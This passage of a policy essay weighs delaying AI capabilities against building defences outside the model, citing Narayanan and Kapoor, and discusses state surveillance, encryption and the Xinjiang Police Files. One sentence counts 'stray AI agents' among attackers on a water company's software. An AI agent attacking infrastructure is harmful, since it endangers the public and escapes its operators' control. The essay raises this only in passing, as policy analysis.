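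The buffer gives governments a reason to delay the spread of a capability even if they can't prevent it. Withholding a model's weights for six months, or slowing a rival with chip controls, may give defenders useful time. But the time is wasted if nobody uses it to install repairs, and defenders can't prepare for a capability that a developer keeps secret.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for defences outside the model, because safeguards inside it lack the context needed to stop most misuse. An email asking a customer to check an invoice may be honest or part of a fraud, and the model that writes it doesn't always have the information to distinguish the two. But an email filter can check the sender and the link, and the bank can query an unusual payment. These defences also work against messages that people write themselves,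 or produce with an open-weight model that never refuses.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that non-proliferation would concentrate AI in a few companies, so that one flaw or one bad decision could affect everyone. They prefer many developers and many layers of defence. This is nearly the opposite of the numerical reading, in which each additional holder adds to the danger. Which advice is better depends on how much damage one attacker can do before the defences respond. A bank can survive thousands of attempted frauds, but a single release of a contagious pathogen might start a pandemic. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020, and Britain became the first Western country to approve a vaccine that December. Although this was extraordinarily fast, well over a million people had already died.

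For many attacks, however, stronger defences help almost regardless of who controls the AI. A water company that repairs its software is safer from Chinese military hackers, criminals and stray AI agents, without having to know which of them will attack. Its repairs also threaten China much less than an effort to dominate AI would, so they are less likely to provoke a race.

### When the government is the threat

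Defences of this kind don't protect people from a government that already controls the police, the telephone network and the registry of identity cards. A state that wants to read its citizens' messages can order the phone company to hand them over, and better firewalls won't prevent that.

Citizens can partly protect themselves with end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message and so denies a government much of the text it would want to analyse. But the government can block the apps that use it, as China has done with Signal, or search people's phones at checkpoints, as police did in Xinjiang. Independent courts and laws against buying location data offer stronger protection. They limit what one particular government may do, but a government that intends to repress its people will try to remove them.

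The international measures of autumn 2026 barely address the danger of a government watching its own population. The Paris Call instead gives priority to testing for hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. China is unlikely to sign an agreement that would let foreigners inspect its police databases, and the United States might well refuse too.

Better cyber defences can even help a repressive government. In 2022 an international group of news organisations published the Xinjiang Police Files, which included internal instructions for guarding the camps and thousands of photographs of detainees. A hacker had taken the files from police computers. Software that finds and repairs security flaws would make similar thefts harder.
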